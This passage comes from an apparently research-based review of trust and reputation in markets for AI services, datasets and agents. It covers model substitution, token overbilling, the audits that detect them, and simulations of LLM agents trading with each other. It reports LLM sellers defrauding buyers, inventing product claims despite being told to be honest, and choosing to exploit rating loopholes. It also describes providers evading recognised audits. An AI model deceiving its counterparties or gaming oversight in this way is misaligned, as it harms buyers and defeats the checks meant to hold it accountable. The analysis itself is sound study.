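The proof also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the forger's service. It therefore covers a seller whose reputation is entirely invented, but not one that has served real customers well and then decides to steal. Those customers' payments would still count in the seller's favor until they fell outside the 90-day window.

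### Do payments measure quality?

Ramji and colleagues tested how well their ratings predicted which new provider a buyer would pay next. The best version ranked the right provider first for 23.6 percent of buyers, compared with 3.7 percent for a ranking by number of customers. This test measures popularity among similar buyers and doesn't show whether the buyers got what they paid for.

When buyers pay first, the ledger records a buyer's first payment the same way whether the seller then delivers or cheats. A rating that counted only first payments would therefore give sellers no reason to be honest, even if nobody could forge it.

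A second payment is better evidence, since a buyer who felt cheated would probably go elsewhere. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider, instead of the amount paid, the share of correct first choices rose from 22.8 to 25.5 percent. But 51 percent of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment. Some of those buyers may have been disappointed, while others may have needed the service only once. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day data, only 3,656 made any payment in the following month.

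Payment ratings also impose a version of Friedman and Resnick's dues on newcomers. A new seller has no score until a connected customer tries it, and a new buyer has no past payments to calculate scores from. The researchers suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved providers, which brings back the central authority these markets were meant to avoid.

### Limiting what a seller can steal

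A market can also accept that some sellers will cheat and limit how much they can take. Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to do this, using a network in which each agent extends a fixed amount of trust, measured in money, to certain others. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller, directly or through other agents. The system then reserves that amount of trust until the buyer reports on the result:

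- After a good report, the reserved trust becomes available again, and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount of the payment.
- After a neutral report, the reserved trust becomes available again and nothing else changes.
- After a bad report, the reserved trust disappears for good.

Suppose honest agents extend trust to a group of cheats through only two links, each worth 10. At any moment, the honest agents can lose at most 20 to the group. The cheats can create thousands of identities and declare unlimited trust in one another, but every payment from an honest buyer must still cross one of the two links. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit.

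Newcomers pay an entry fee they can't recover. A seller that pays 10 receives 10 of starting trust from one of a few agents that everyone assumes to be honest. If it then cheats buyers out of 10 and loses that trust, it has gained nothing, and a new identity would cost another 10. Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, but this one is proportional to the amount a newcomer could steal.

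Dishonest buyers could try to destroy trust between honest agents by filing false complaints. But they must first pay honest sellers, and the system limits how many links a payment can cross. If the limit is four, every dollar they pay lets them destroy at most three dollars of trust.

The limit on losses rises as a seller earns trust. A seller that completes a hundred sales worth 1 each to different buyers, all with good reports, gains 100 of new trust and could then steal that much before the complaints arrive. Gatta and colleagues model this same temptation. AgentValve limits the damage, but the seller still has a motive to cheat.

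Approving a typical payment on Ethereum costs between $0.04 and $0.21, or 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment. The system therefore makes more sense for larger payments than for single one-cent requests.

It also depends on buyers noticing that they have been cheated and reporting it before a deadline. If a buyer misses the deadline, the system treats the result as neutral and releases the reserved trust. A seller whose cheating goes unnoticed can therefore use the same trust to cheat again, and its total takings have no limit.

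## Can buyers of AI services and data tell when they have been cheated?

Like every rating system, AgentValve can limit only the cheating that buyers notice. Someone who orders a parcel knows within days whether it arrived, but an AI provider's customer may not notice when a plausible answer comes from a cheaper model than the one on the bill. A buyer of training data may not discover a fault for months. Economists call something a "credence good" if buyers cannot reliably judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a familiar example, and many AI services are nearly credence goods too.

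Deterrence depends on how much more likely a bad signal is after cheating (probability β) than after honest work (probability α). It also depends on how soon the signal arrives and whether buyers can trace it to one seller.

### How a provider saves money after payment

Customers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The customer names a model, sends a request and gets text back. The model runs on the provider's machines, where the customer cannot look, and a large model is expensive to run. A provider can cut the cost in several ways:

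- It can answer with a smaller model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a provider that advertises the version of Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters and serves the one with 70 billion.
- It can compress the model, storing each parameter in 8 bits or fewer instead of 16. Engineers call this quantization. The compressed model needs less memory and often runs faster.
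- It can do either of these on only a fraction of requests, which is harder to detect.

All three are forms of model substitution, in which a host serves a cheaper or altered AI model in place of the one it advertised and billed for. The host cheats by charging for the full model without telling the customer about the substitution. Compression itself is not dishonest, and many hosts openly sell compressed versions.

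A provider can also run the right model but save computation, for example by cutting its reasoning short or dropping the early part of a long conversation. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten gateways, which are companies that sell access to many developers' models through one account. In a 25-turn conversation through the official service, OpenAI's GPT-4o recalled facts from earlier turns in all five runs. Through one gateway, it did so in only one or two of the five runs by the end of the conversation. The gateway may have dropped part of the conversation or switched models, and a customer could not tell which.

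### Why one answer reveals almost nothing

A language model's output is partly random, so even the advertised model gives different answers to the same question. Answers can differ even without this randomness. Cai and colleagues set several services to pick the most likely word every time and compared the results with their own copies of the same models. Over 100 test questions, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because the services used different hardware and software.

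A wrong answer is weak evidence too, because good models also make mistakes. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a service sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini whose answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In their tests on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o mini got 44.61 percent right and the Qwen model 42.93 percent, so a wrong answer is only 1.03 times as likely from the substitute. If customers punished every wrong answer, the penalties needed to deter the switch would cost an honest provider about 33 times what the switch would save.

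Harder questions separate the two models better. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4o mini got 14.44 percent right and the Qwen model got 3.33 percent. The cost to an honest provider then falls to about eight times the saving. A tester who wants to catch the switch four times in five, and accepts a 5 percent risk of accusing an honest provider, would need about 5,400 science questions or a little over 40 of the mathematics problems.

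### The first audits

In 2025 Cai and colleagues tested the main ways of checking a model from outside. The simplest is to ask the model what it is. Models usually gave their model family and developer, but they reliably answered fewer than 5 percent of questions about size or compression. A provider can also instruct a model to give a false name.

A second method trains a classifier to recognize each model's writing style. In earlier work, such classifiers identified different models about 98 percent of the time and told a larger model from a smaller one in the same series about 80 percent of the time. When Cai and colleagues tried to tell full models from compressed copies, every classifier scored close to 50 percent, no better than guessing.

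Standard tests of ability were little better for distinguishing a full model from its compressed copy. The full 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.17 percent on a broad knowledge test, and its compressed copy scored 77.84 percent. On GPQA, the compressed copy scored higher.

The most promising text-only method tests whether a large sample of the service's answers could have come from the same model as a sample from a trusted copy. It could detect some compressed models when they answered every request. But when the compressed model answered only a fifth of requests, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

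Providers can also evade any audit they recognize. If the test questions are public, a provider can send those to the model it advertises and everything else to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues found stronger evidence in the probabilities a model assigns to each word, but many providers don't reveal them, and a dishonest provider has good reason not to. They saw more promise in hardware that can prove which program it is running.

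### Audits that combine many requests

Two audits from 2026 handle partial substitution much better by collecting weak evidence over many requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents one called IRIS, which requests random numbers or strings of digits from the service. Each model has its own bias toward certain numbers and patterns, so the replies can be used to identify it. The auditor first collects replies from the official service and from possible substitutes, then trains a classifier to recognize replies that would be unusual for the advertised model.

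A longer reply would not replace more requests. If a provider sends one request in ten to a substitute, nine replies in ten come from the real model however long they are. Suppose the substitute gives itself away in a share q of its replies and handles a share ε of requests. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such reply, the auditor needs about

3/(ε × q)

requests. With q = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, that is 50. To keep the risk of a false accusation below 5 percent, the real model must produce a reply of that kind less than once in a thousand requests. When the two models are too similar for that, the number of requests grows with 1/ε², so halving the share of substituted requests quadruples the cost of the audit.

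Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on 17 commercial and open models, imitating a cheating gateway by mixing real replies from two models at a time. With 80 requests, IRIS detected the substitute 85 percent of the time on average when it handled 30 percent of traffic, and wrongly flagged honest traffic 1.7 percent of the time. The detection rate covers only 218 of the 272 pairs, because the other 54 were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related. A smaller model from the same family is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money without customers noticing.

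The low rate of false alarms was also measured only on honest traffic from the same service that the auditor had used as a reference. When the researchers compared several hosts of one open model, IRIS could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to real differences in compression and computing software. A customer who treated any difference as fraud would accuse many honest hosts.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed an audit to allow for such differences. It needs a copy of the advertised model and 200 ordinary requests, and works as follows:

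1. The auditor sends the requests and runs each answer through the copy, measuring how surprising the copy finds the words.
2. Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to make all their answers somewhat more or less surprising. The auditor removes this shift by adjusting one setting, the temperature, which controls how random the copy's choices are.
3. The auditor counts the answers that are still very surprising. A substitute model leaves more of these, because it writes individual passages that the advertised model would rarely produce.
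4. The auditor flags the host if the count is higher than the advertised model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The threshold is between five and eight surprising answers out of 200. Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 honest hosts of two open models. The highest false-alarm rate for any host was 6.9 percent. When a substitute handled 10 percent of requests, the audit detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges, plus a few minutes of computing to score the answers.

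The method has limits. In one test the substitute was the previous version of the advertised model, running on its developer's own platform. When answers were long, the audit caught the substitution at most 7 percent of the time, even when the older model handled a quarter of requests. Hosts that compressed the model to 4 bits passed when answers were short. The audit also flagged, at least 79 percent of the time, a host that openly adds its own instructions to every request. Because the method needs a copy of the model, customers cannot use it to check proprietary models such as GPT or Claude.

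Batch audits greatly improve deterrence even when they miss most cheats. In the hardest of the four main tests, API-TAIL caught 33 percent of cheats, and the worst false-alarm rate was 3.5 percent. If customers punished a provider only when an audit flagged it, the penalty would have to be about 3.4 times what the provider could save by cheating between audits to deter cheating. An honest provider would lose an average of about 12 percent of that saving to false alarms. That compares with 33 times the saving when customers react to single answers to science questions.

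Someone still has to run the audit and publish the result. Sixteen cents is little for a company that spends thousands on a model, but most of the benefit goes to other customers, as it does when one buyer tries out an unknown seller. The audit also works only if the provider doesn't recognize it as a test. API-TAIL uses ordinary conversations, code and mathematics problems, which look more like normal traffic than requests for random digits do.

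### Unofficial resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied unofficial resellers of access to AI models, a market where the theory would predict trouble. Some AI companies don't sell to customers in certain countries, and many researchers find the official prices too high. The resellers offer access to the same models without the regional limits, often at a discount. The team found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

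These sellers have little to lose. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing, and a seller that may soon close has a low discount factor. Eleven of the services ran on the same family of free software, which presumably makes it easy to reopen under another name.

Between September and December 2025 the researchers tested 24 endpoints, eight models at each of three of the more popular services. They used a fingerprinting tool that compares answers to a set of questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed because their answers matched a different model from the one on sale. Three more matched the right model but differed from it more than expected. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3 percent of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would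 produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms alone can't explain the failures.

The failures do not all look like attempts to save money:

| What the customer ordered | What the answers resembled | Endpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-Chat | A small open model from another developer | 4 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | DeepSeek's model without reasoning | 2 |
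| GPT-4o mini or GPT-5 mini | A larger OpenAI model | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier version of it | 1 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence of substitution for profit. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a model with only nine billion parameters. But their scores on the AIME problems were only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official service's, a much smaller drop than such a weak model should cause. The tool can identify only models in its library, so the real substitute may have been a stronger model outside it.

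The largest drop in accuracy came from endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. Each reseller's answers matched those from Google's service between 49.57 and 49.65 percent of the time, so the drops probably have a common cause, perhaps a shared setting or supplier. Customers got less accurate answers whether or not the model was swapped, but these results are not evidence that anyone swapped it.

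It is even harder to tell what caused other irregularities. In about a third of the endpoint-test pairs, response times varied more than twice as much as the official service's. A reseller switching between models would cause this, but so would overloaded machines or a supplier that often fails.

Price did not help customers find an honest reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no link between a reseller's price, relative to the official one, and the loss of accuracy, though with 24 endpoints they could have missed a moderate link. One reseller charged the full official price for a model sold as GPT-5 that failed the fingerprint check. A quality premium keeps a seller honest only if customers can catch it cheating; otherwise it makes cheating more profitable.

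Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways, nine of which offered GPT-5. They trained classifiers that correctly identified 97 percent of answers from the official GPT-5. At five of the nine gateways, the classifiers identified between 89 and 97 percent of answers as GPT-5's, and at the other four, between 13 and 71 percent. The five that look honest show that a middleman need not degrade the service. The lower shares at the other four suggest that those gateways substituted another model, although unusual settings could also make the real GPT-5 harder to recognize.

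### Honest hosts that look dishonest

Anyone may run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and dozens of companies sell access to the same models. A customer can compare these hosts directly, which should make cheating easier to detect, although the hosts also differ for innocent reasons.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services hosting OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems ranged from 41.5 to 51.0 percent in the paper's detailed results, though its summary gives a wider gap of 12.5 points. The six services that ran compressed versions scored 9 points lower on average than the 13 that ran the full model. There was no such gap on simple knowledge tests, which fits the small differences Cai and colleagues found. Several compressed versions had names such as "Turbo", so an informed customer could have known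 what to expect.

A gap between two individual hosts' scores is hard to interpret. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and if a model gets about half of them right, chance alone can easily move its score by nine percentage points or more. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a review of published tests of compressed models, found that many of the reported losses in accuracy were smaller than the random variation in the tests. A single comparison may therefore miss a clear loss of accuracy in a compressed model, or show a loss where there is none.

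Mistakes in setting up a model can also cause poor results. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, received complaints about poor scores from its open models. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of these complaints to wrong settings. It also reports "widespread" differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts. Moonshot released a set of tests for customers and hosts to run, one of which measures how reliably the model uses software tools, an ability that depends heavily on setup. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who tried to match Moonshot's results with a copy of Kimi K2 that he ran himself. He first had to debug it, partly by using a newer version of the template that puts conversations into the form the model expects. He was not selling the service to anyone, so he had no reason to cheat, and the same fault at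 a commercial host could also be an honest mistake.

In the theory's terms, these faults raise α. Public tests can lower α by helping honest hosts find their mistakes. Moonshot also plans to rank hosts publicly, which would give hosts a reason to care about accuracy. But the full set of tests takes about 15 hours on 16 specialized processors, so few customers will run it themselves.

Even a well-informed customer may not know what it is buying. The French government runs a site where people compare answers from different models, and *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site's operators could not always see or control whether a host had compressed a model. Customers may not be able to judge this from the price either. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charged close to the official price for popular open models, while speed and the length of text they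 accepted varied.

### Bills for work that nobody can see

Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The customer relies on the provider to count the tokens, and the same text can be divided in more than one way. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a model that writes "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens. The provider could claim that the model wrote "Morocco" as three tokens instead of one, and charge more for the same text.

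The opportunity is larger with models that reason at length before they answer. Many providers charge for this reasoning but keep it secret, partly to stop competitors from copying it. *CoIn* (2025) notes that hidden tokens often outnumber the visible ones. A provider could report more hidden tokens than the model produced. It could also instruct the model to think for longer than the question needs, a practice that *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) includes under "token inflation". In that case even an accurate count would not reveal the overcharge.

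Overbilling is the purest case of the credence-good problem, because the answer is equally good whether or not the bill is honest. Customers' ratings of the answer therefore give later buyers no information about the seller's honesty. Since α and β are equal, such ratings cannot deter cheating, however patient the seller is or however much future trade is at stake.

An auditor with access to the model can do better. Velasco and colleagues compare the number of tokens the provider reports with the number the model would typically use for the same text, and add up the differences over many answers. In their tests, this exposed false counts within about 70 answers, with less than a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest provider. But in *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in laboratory tests that providers can fool this audit and two others, because all three rely on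 evidence the provider controls.

It is not clear how common overbilling is in practice. Lin and colleagues checked the ten gateways' charges for GPT-4o against their published prices. Eight charged the expected amount, one charged 7.6 percent too much and one 62.8 percent too much. The check relied on the gateways' own token counts, so it could detect wrong prices but not false counts. One of the eight reported about 365,000 tokens of output for a set of questions that took about 201,000 on the official service. The gateway may have used a wordier model or inflated the count, and its bill would have passed the check either way.

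### Faults in data and labels

Companies that train AI models buy text, images and recordings. They also buy labels, which are judgments that people add to data, such as whether a photo shows a tumor or which of two answers is better. The buyer pays the supplier first and sees the effects of the data only after training a model on it and putting the model to use, which can take months. If a supplier has a discount factor of 0.8 per month, a penalty that arrives after six months must be nearly four times as large as an immediate one to have the same effect.

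Buyers usually mix data from several suppliers, which makes careless work hard to trace. Suppose a company buys equal numbers of labels from ten suppliers. Nine of them get 5 percent of labels wrong, and the tenth is careless and gets 25 percent wrong. The overall error rate rises from 5 to 7 percent. The company may notice that its model is slightly worse than expected, but bad luck in training or a poor design could have the same effect. Even if it suspects the labels, any of the ten suppliers could be responsible. To find out for certain, it would have to retrain the model without each supplier's data in turn, which is often too expensive, so many faults are never discovered.

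A buyer can shorten the delay, and tell which supplier is at fault, by checking each supplier's labels before mixing them. One common method is to hide items with known answers among the rest. With the error rates above, 50 such items are enough to catch the careless supplier 98 percent of the time and reject a careful one only about 1 percent of the time, if the buyer rejects any supplier who gets seven or more wrong.

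A payment rule can use the same hidden items. Suppose careful work costs a supplier 0.10 more per label than careless work, and one label in 20 is a check. Careless work raises the chance of failing a check by 0.20, so the fine for each failure must be at least

0.10/(0.05 × 0.20) = 10,

or a hundred times the extra cost of one careful label. An honest supplier would pay an average of 0.025 per label in fines for innocent mistakes, and would need a higher price to make up for it. Judging a batch of 50 checks together, as above, wastes much less.

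Hidden checks work only when the buyer knows the right answers and the supplier cannot spot the test items. They also fail when workers paid for their own judgment submit a language model's answers instead, which is increasingly easy to do. If the model is as accurate as a careful person, its answers pass every check, and α and β are equal again. The experiments with machine-written reviews suggest that reading the work may not help either.

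The buyer still loses something, because it wanted independent human judgments. Suppose five people label each item, each is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the buyer takes the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.9 percent of the time. If all five copy the same model, and the model is also wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time. Their agreement also looks like excellent work, and a buyer who pays for agreement will reward it. Peer prediction has a similar weakness, because workers who use the same model can coordinate their reports without communicating.

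Buyers can also pay according to how much the data improve a model on a test the supplier has never seen. This rewards useful data directly, whatever their origin. But the improvement depends on what data the buyer already has. If two suppliers sell similar collections, the first may raise accuracy by three points and the second by almost nothing, though both did the same work. The supplier also has to trust the buyer to report the improvement truthfully, so the rule moves some of the moral hazard from the supplier to the buyer.

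### Why buyers can't simply look first

Inspection before payment would solve the problem for most goods, such as used cars, because a buyer who decides not to pay leaves without the goods. But a buyer who has examined a whole dataset can copy it and then has no reason to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow.

A seller gives away less by showing a sample, but the buyer needs to choose the records at random, because the seller would choose its best work. With a random sample of 200 records from a collection of 100,000, the buyer can estimate well how many contain common errors, but can learn little about rare content, which may be the reason for buying the data. If the collection contains 50 valuable records, such as scans of an unusual disease, the sample will include none of them 90 percent of the time. The buyer also can't learn much from a small sample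 about how much the collection overlaps with data it already owns, or anything about whether the seller has sold the collection to competitors.

A rough check after purchase, like the one in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, may therefore be the best a buyer can get. It protects the seller from copying but brings back the problem of paying first.

### When the purchase is a finished task

Customers increasingly pay AI agents for whole tasks, such as writing a program or booking a trip. A long task makes small differences in quality easier to see. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps fails 39 percent of the time, and one that makes a mistake on 2 percent fails 64 percent of the time. But the worse agent is only 1.6 times as likely to fail, so one failure is weak evidence that the customer got the worse agent.

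The cause of a failure is also harder to find, because the agent may have used a model from one company, tools from another and data from a third, and the customer's own instructions may have been unclear. Some failures appear at once, as when a program doesn't run, but others, such as a security flaw, may stay hidden for years.

| Purchase | Signal the buyer gets | Delay | Can the buyer trace a fault to the seller? |
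| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parcel | The item is missing, damaged or not as described | Days | Usually, though the carrier may be at fault |
| API call | One answer reveals little; a batch of 80 to 200 can reveal a different model; no answer reveals a false token count | Seconds for an answer, but a batch reveals nothing until someone tests it | Partly; settings, software faults and a reseller's own suppliers can look like cheating |
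| Dataset or labels | Errors on hidden check items; later, a weaker model | Days for checks, months for the model, often never | Yes if the buyer checks each supplier's work separately, rarely after mixing |
| Agent's task | The result passes or fails the customer's checks | Minutes for obvious failures, up to years for hidden ones | Often not; the model, tools, data and instructions may all contribute |

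## Do language-model agents respond to reputation as the theory assumes?

When language models are the buyers and sellers, researchers can run the same market many times, change one sentence in an agent's instructions, and see whether sellers protect their reputations and buyers avoid dishonest sellers. Several teams did this in 2026, but they used only models released in 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest agents now in use.

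### Sellers whom buyers can recognize

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market resembling car repair, using agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a large problem or a small one and cannot tell which it has. A full repair costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem, while a cheap repair costs 2 and fixes only the small one. A successful repair is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.60. Once a buyer has chosen a seller, the seller diagnoses the problem, picks a repair and charges either of its two posted prices. The seller can do too little work, do too much, or charge the price of a full repair for a cheap one.

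Each market ran for 16 rounds. In some markets the sellers kept the same names throughout, so buyers could recognize a seller that had failed to fix their problem. In others the names changed every round. The researchers also varied the sentence in the sellers' prompt that stated their objective. The table shows how often sellers gave a large problem only the cheap repair. The figures for people come from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with nearly the same design.

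| Sellers | Names change every round | Names last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, maximize own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, maximize joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

Lasting names had little effect on fraud, while the stated objective changed it almost completely. The 13-point drop among sellers without an objective may even overstate the effect of lasting names. Erlei and Meub estimate a difference of only about 6 points when they count the repairs these sellers planned for every buyer, including those who went elsewhere.

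Lasting names also had a mixed effect on the gains from trade. They raised the market's total income from about 14.60 to 20.10 per round when sellers had no stated objective, but lowered it from about 15 to 9.75 when the prompt told sellers to maximize their own payoff. Total income would have been 24 per round with honest repairs and full participation.

Standard theory predicts that lasting names will make no difference in this experiment. Each agent sees only its own history, so a cheated buyer cannot warn the others. Every agent also knows that the sixteenth round is the last, so sellers should have no reason to be honest in that round or, by backward induction, in any earlier one. The self-interested sellers therefore behaved much as predicted. The experiment doesn't show how they would respond to public ratings in a market with no known end, where reputation can work in theory.

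The sellers prompted to be kind by aiming for the highest joint payoff charged so little that the four in each market together lost about 60 over the 16 rounds. A real business could not sustain such losses for long.

### Buyers who keep paying

The GPT-5.1 buyers mostly kept buying, although the theory assumes that buyers punish cheats by leaving. In the markets with self-interested sellers and lasting names, a buyer paid about 4.10 on average for a repair that worked half the time. The expected gain was therefore 5 − 4.10 = 0.90, well below the 1.60 for staying out. Over 16 rounds, the four buyers in a market earned about 55 in total, but they could have earned 102 by never buying.

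Erlei and Meub found that buyers entered once prices were low enough and paid little attention to what those prices would lead a seller to do. The clearest example comes from single-round markets in which sellers had to charge for the repair they actually did:

- Sellers with no stated objective asked on average for 4 for the cheap repair and 7 for the full one. They made 2 on the first and 1 on the second, so a profit-minded seller would always do the cheap repair. A buyer could then expect to gain 5 − 4 = 1, less than by staying out. Every buyer bought.
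- Self-interested sellers asked for 5 and 9. They made 3 either way and had nothing to gain from the wrong repair. With honest treatment a buyer would have gained 3 on average, but nobody bought.

The second group of sellers did plan to cheat, so the buyers were right to avoid them. But a buyer who looked at the margins would have trusted the first group even less.

Buyers also mostly chose the cheapest offer. A seller with any customers usually had about three of the four buyers, compared with 1.5 in the human experiment, and prices were mostly lower than people had paid. This is a problem for reputation because a seller who wins customers on price alone earns nothing extra from a good record. Kranton's objection that competition can eliminate the quality premium seems especially relevant to these buyers.

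### Honesty that the incentives do not explain

By contrast, sellers in a simulation reported in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) were honest much more often than their incentives required. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's older GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost 4 to make, sold for 8 and was worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost 2, sold for 3 and was worth 4. A seller who advertised high quality earned 4 by delivering it and 6 by delivering low quality instead. Buyers gave each purchase a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and everyone could see the totals.

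In a second version, sellers can also attach a warrant to a claim, staking money on its truth. The stake for a high-quality claim is 8. A buyer who receives low quality can pay 1 to challenge the claim and win the stake, which turns the seller's gain of 6 into a loss of 2. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, a seller can expect to earn 6 − 8p from lying under a warrant. Honesty pays better once p is above one quarter.

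| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality units sold as high quality | 46 (13%) | 14 (3%) |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

Deception fell by more than two-thirds and both sides gained, but the reported profits raise a doubt about the cause. The 14 false sales earned 84 in total, or 6 each, so these profits include no lost stakes. Either sellers left the warrant off their false claims or buyers didn't challenge them. A threat can deter without being carried out, but here a seller could avoid it by offering no warrant, and the product would still have sold.

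The buyers had far more money than they could spend. They bought every unit on offer in every condition, at fixed prices, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's sales. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a profit-maximizing seller in the ratings-only market would lie in every round. With a budget of 18 per round, it could make nine low-quality units, sell them all as high quality and earn 54, whereas selling four high-quality units honestly would earn 16. The GPT-4o sellers nevertheless lied about only 13 percent of the units they sold.

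The sellers' prompt may explain some of this honesty. It included the statements that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that buyers might not be able to afford everything. Neither possibility came true, but the sellers may have acted on the prompt rather than their experience.

Other changes in the text that sellers saw had large effects too. When the researchers opened a message channel between sellers and posted news of rising fees, a price war or a debt crisis, false sales in the ratings-only market fell to between 7 and 10 per run. Financial pressure should have made cheating more tempting, yet false sales fell at least as much as they did when warrants were introduced. After the price-war message, warrants made little difference, with 8.0 false sales per run compared with 9.8. Each average comes from five runs, and results varied widely between runs.

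In every round, Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers about five known weaknesses of rating systems and counted how often the sellers chose the exploitative answer.

| Weakness | Share choosing to exploit it |
| --- | --- |
| The last round, when no reputation is left to protect | 100% |
| A fresh identity that clears bad reviews | 63% |
| The opening rounds, before buyers have seen any ratings | 43% |
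| A quick reputation bought with low prices | 23% |
| A delay before ratings appear | 16% |

These answers are weaker evidence than sales. For example, the question about a fresh identity stated that the seller had already cheated and had many bad reviews, whether or not this was true. Sellers did take fresh identities in the market, though, about ten times per run, or roughly once per seller.

The GPT-4o sellers all accepted the first step of the unravelling argument, that a seller should cheat in the last round, but did not apply the same reasoning to earlier rounds. Trade among the students in Bolton and colleagues' experiment similarly held up until the last two rounds.

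### Learning from lost sales

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* comes closer to testing reputation, because sellers in its simulated market lose sales when their ratings fall. The sellers ran on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each seller saw some of a real product's true attributes and the listings of its rivals before writing its own listing. It could then add other attributes, true or invented.

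In a preliminary test without ratings, models under competitive pressure invented attributes in 63 to 80 percent of listings, depending on the model and the kind of pressure, even though their instructions told them to be honest. Rewording that instruction helped little, except that a warning about penalties lowered the rate to 48 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 percent for Gemini. But one prompt also made beating competitors the seller's only objective, and another told it to ignore generic disclaimers. The results therefore measure how these models resolve conflicting instructions as well as how readily they lie.

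The platform in this market cannot check whether a claim is true. It sees only the rate of complaints, D. If H is the harm from false claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

D = (chance that a misled buyer complains) × H + (chance that a satisfied buyer complains) × (1 − H),

plus random noise. The seller's reputation, r, also runs from 0 to 1. It recovers slowly by itself, and complaints reduce it by

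b(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where b sets the overall strength of the penalty.

The number τ sets a tolerance band. At the paper's value of 0.075, a seller is not penalized for a complaint rate of up to 7.5 percent, so an honest seller stays inside the band if 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The band removes most of the loss that honest sellers suffer from bad luck when every bad rating counts. In the simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91 percent under a strong penalty without a band. However, the band also lets small lies go unpunished.

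The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with a better reputation. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The researchers assume that buyers check the claims of trusted sellers less carefully, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. Without the factor, the most trusted sellers would therefore receive the smallest penalty for the same lie.

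To find out whether this penalty changed the sellers' conduct, the researchers compared four conditions over six rounds:

| Condition | Does lying lower reputation and sales? | Extra message to the seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Neutral advice to review its way of working |
| C | Yes | The same neutral advice |
| D | Yes | A warning that reputation and sales fell after its last change |

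Conditions B and C used neutral messages of about the same length as the warning, delivered at the same moments. Fabrication was almost the same in A, B and C, so losing sales barely changed what the models wrote. In condition D, where a version of the warning stayed in the prompt, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

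A seller in a repeated-game model would see its sales fall, work out that its invented claims were responsible and remove them without a warning. These agents had to make that inference from a few rounds of history, while their prompt stated that leaving out a rival's attractive attribute would lose buyers. The warning removed most of the need for that inference by identifying the last change as the cause.

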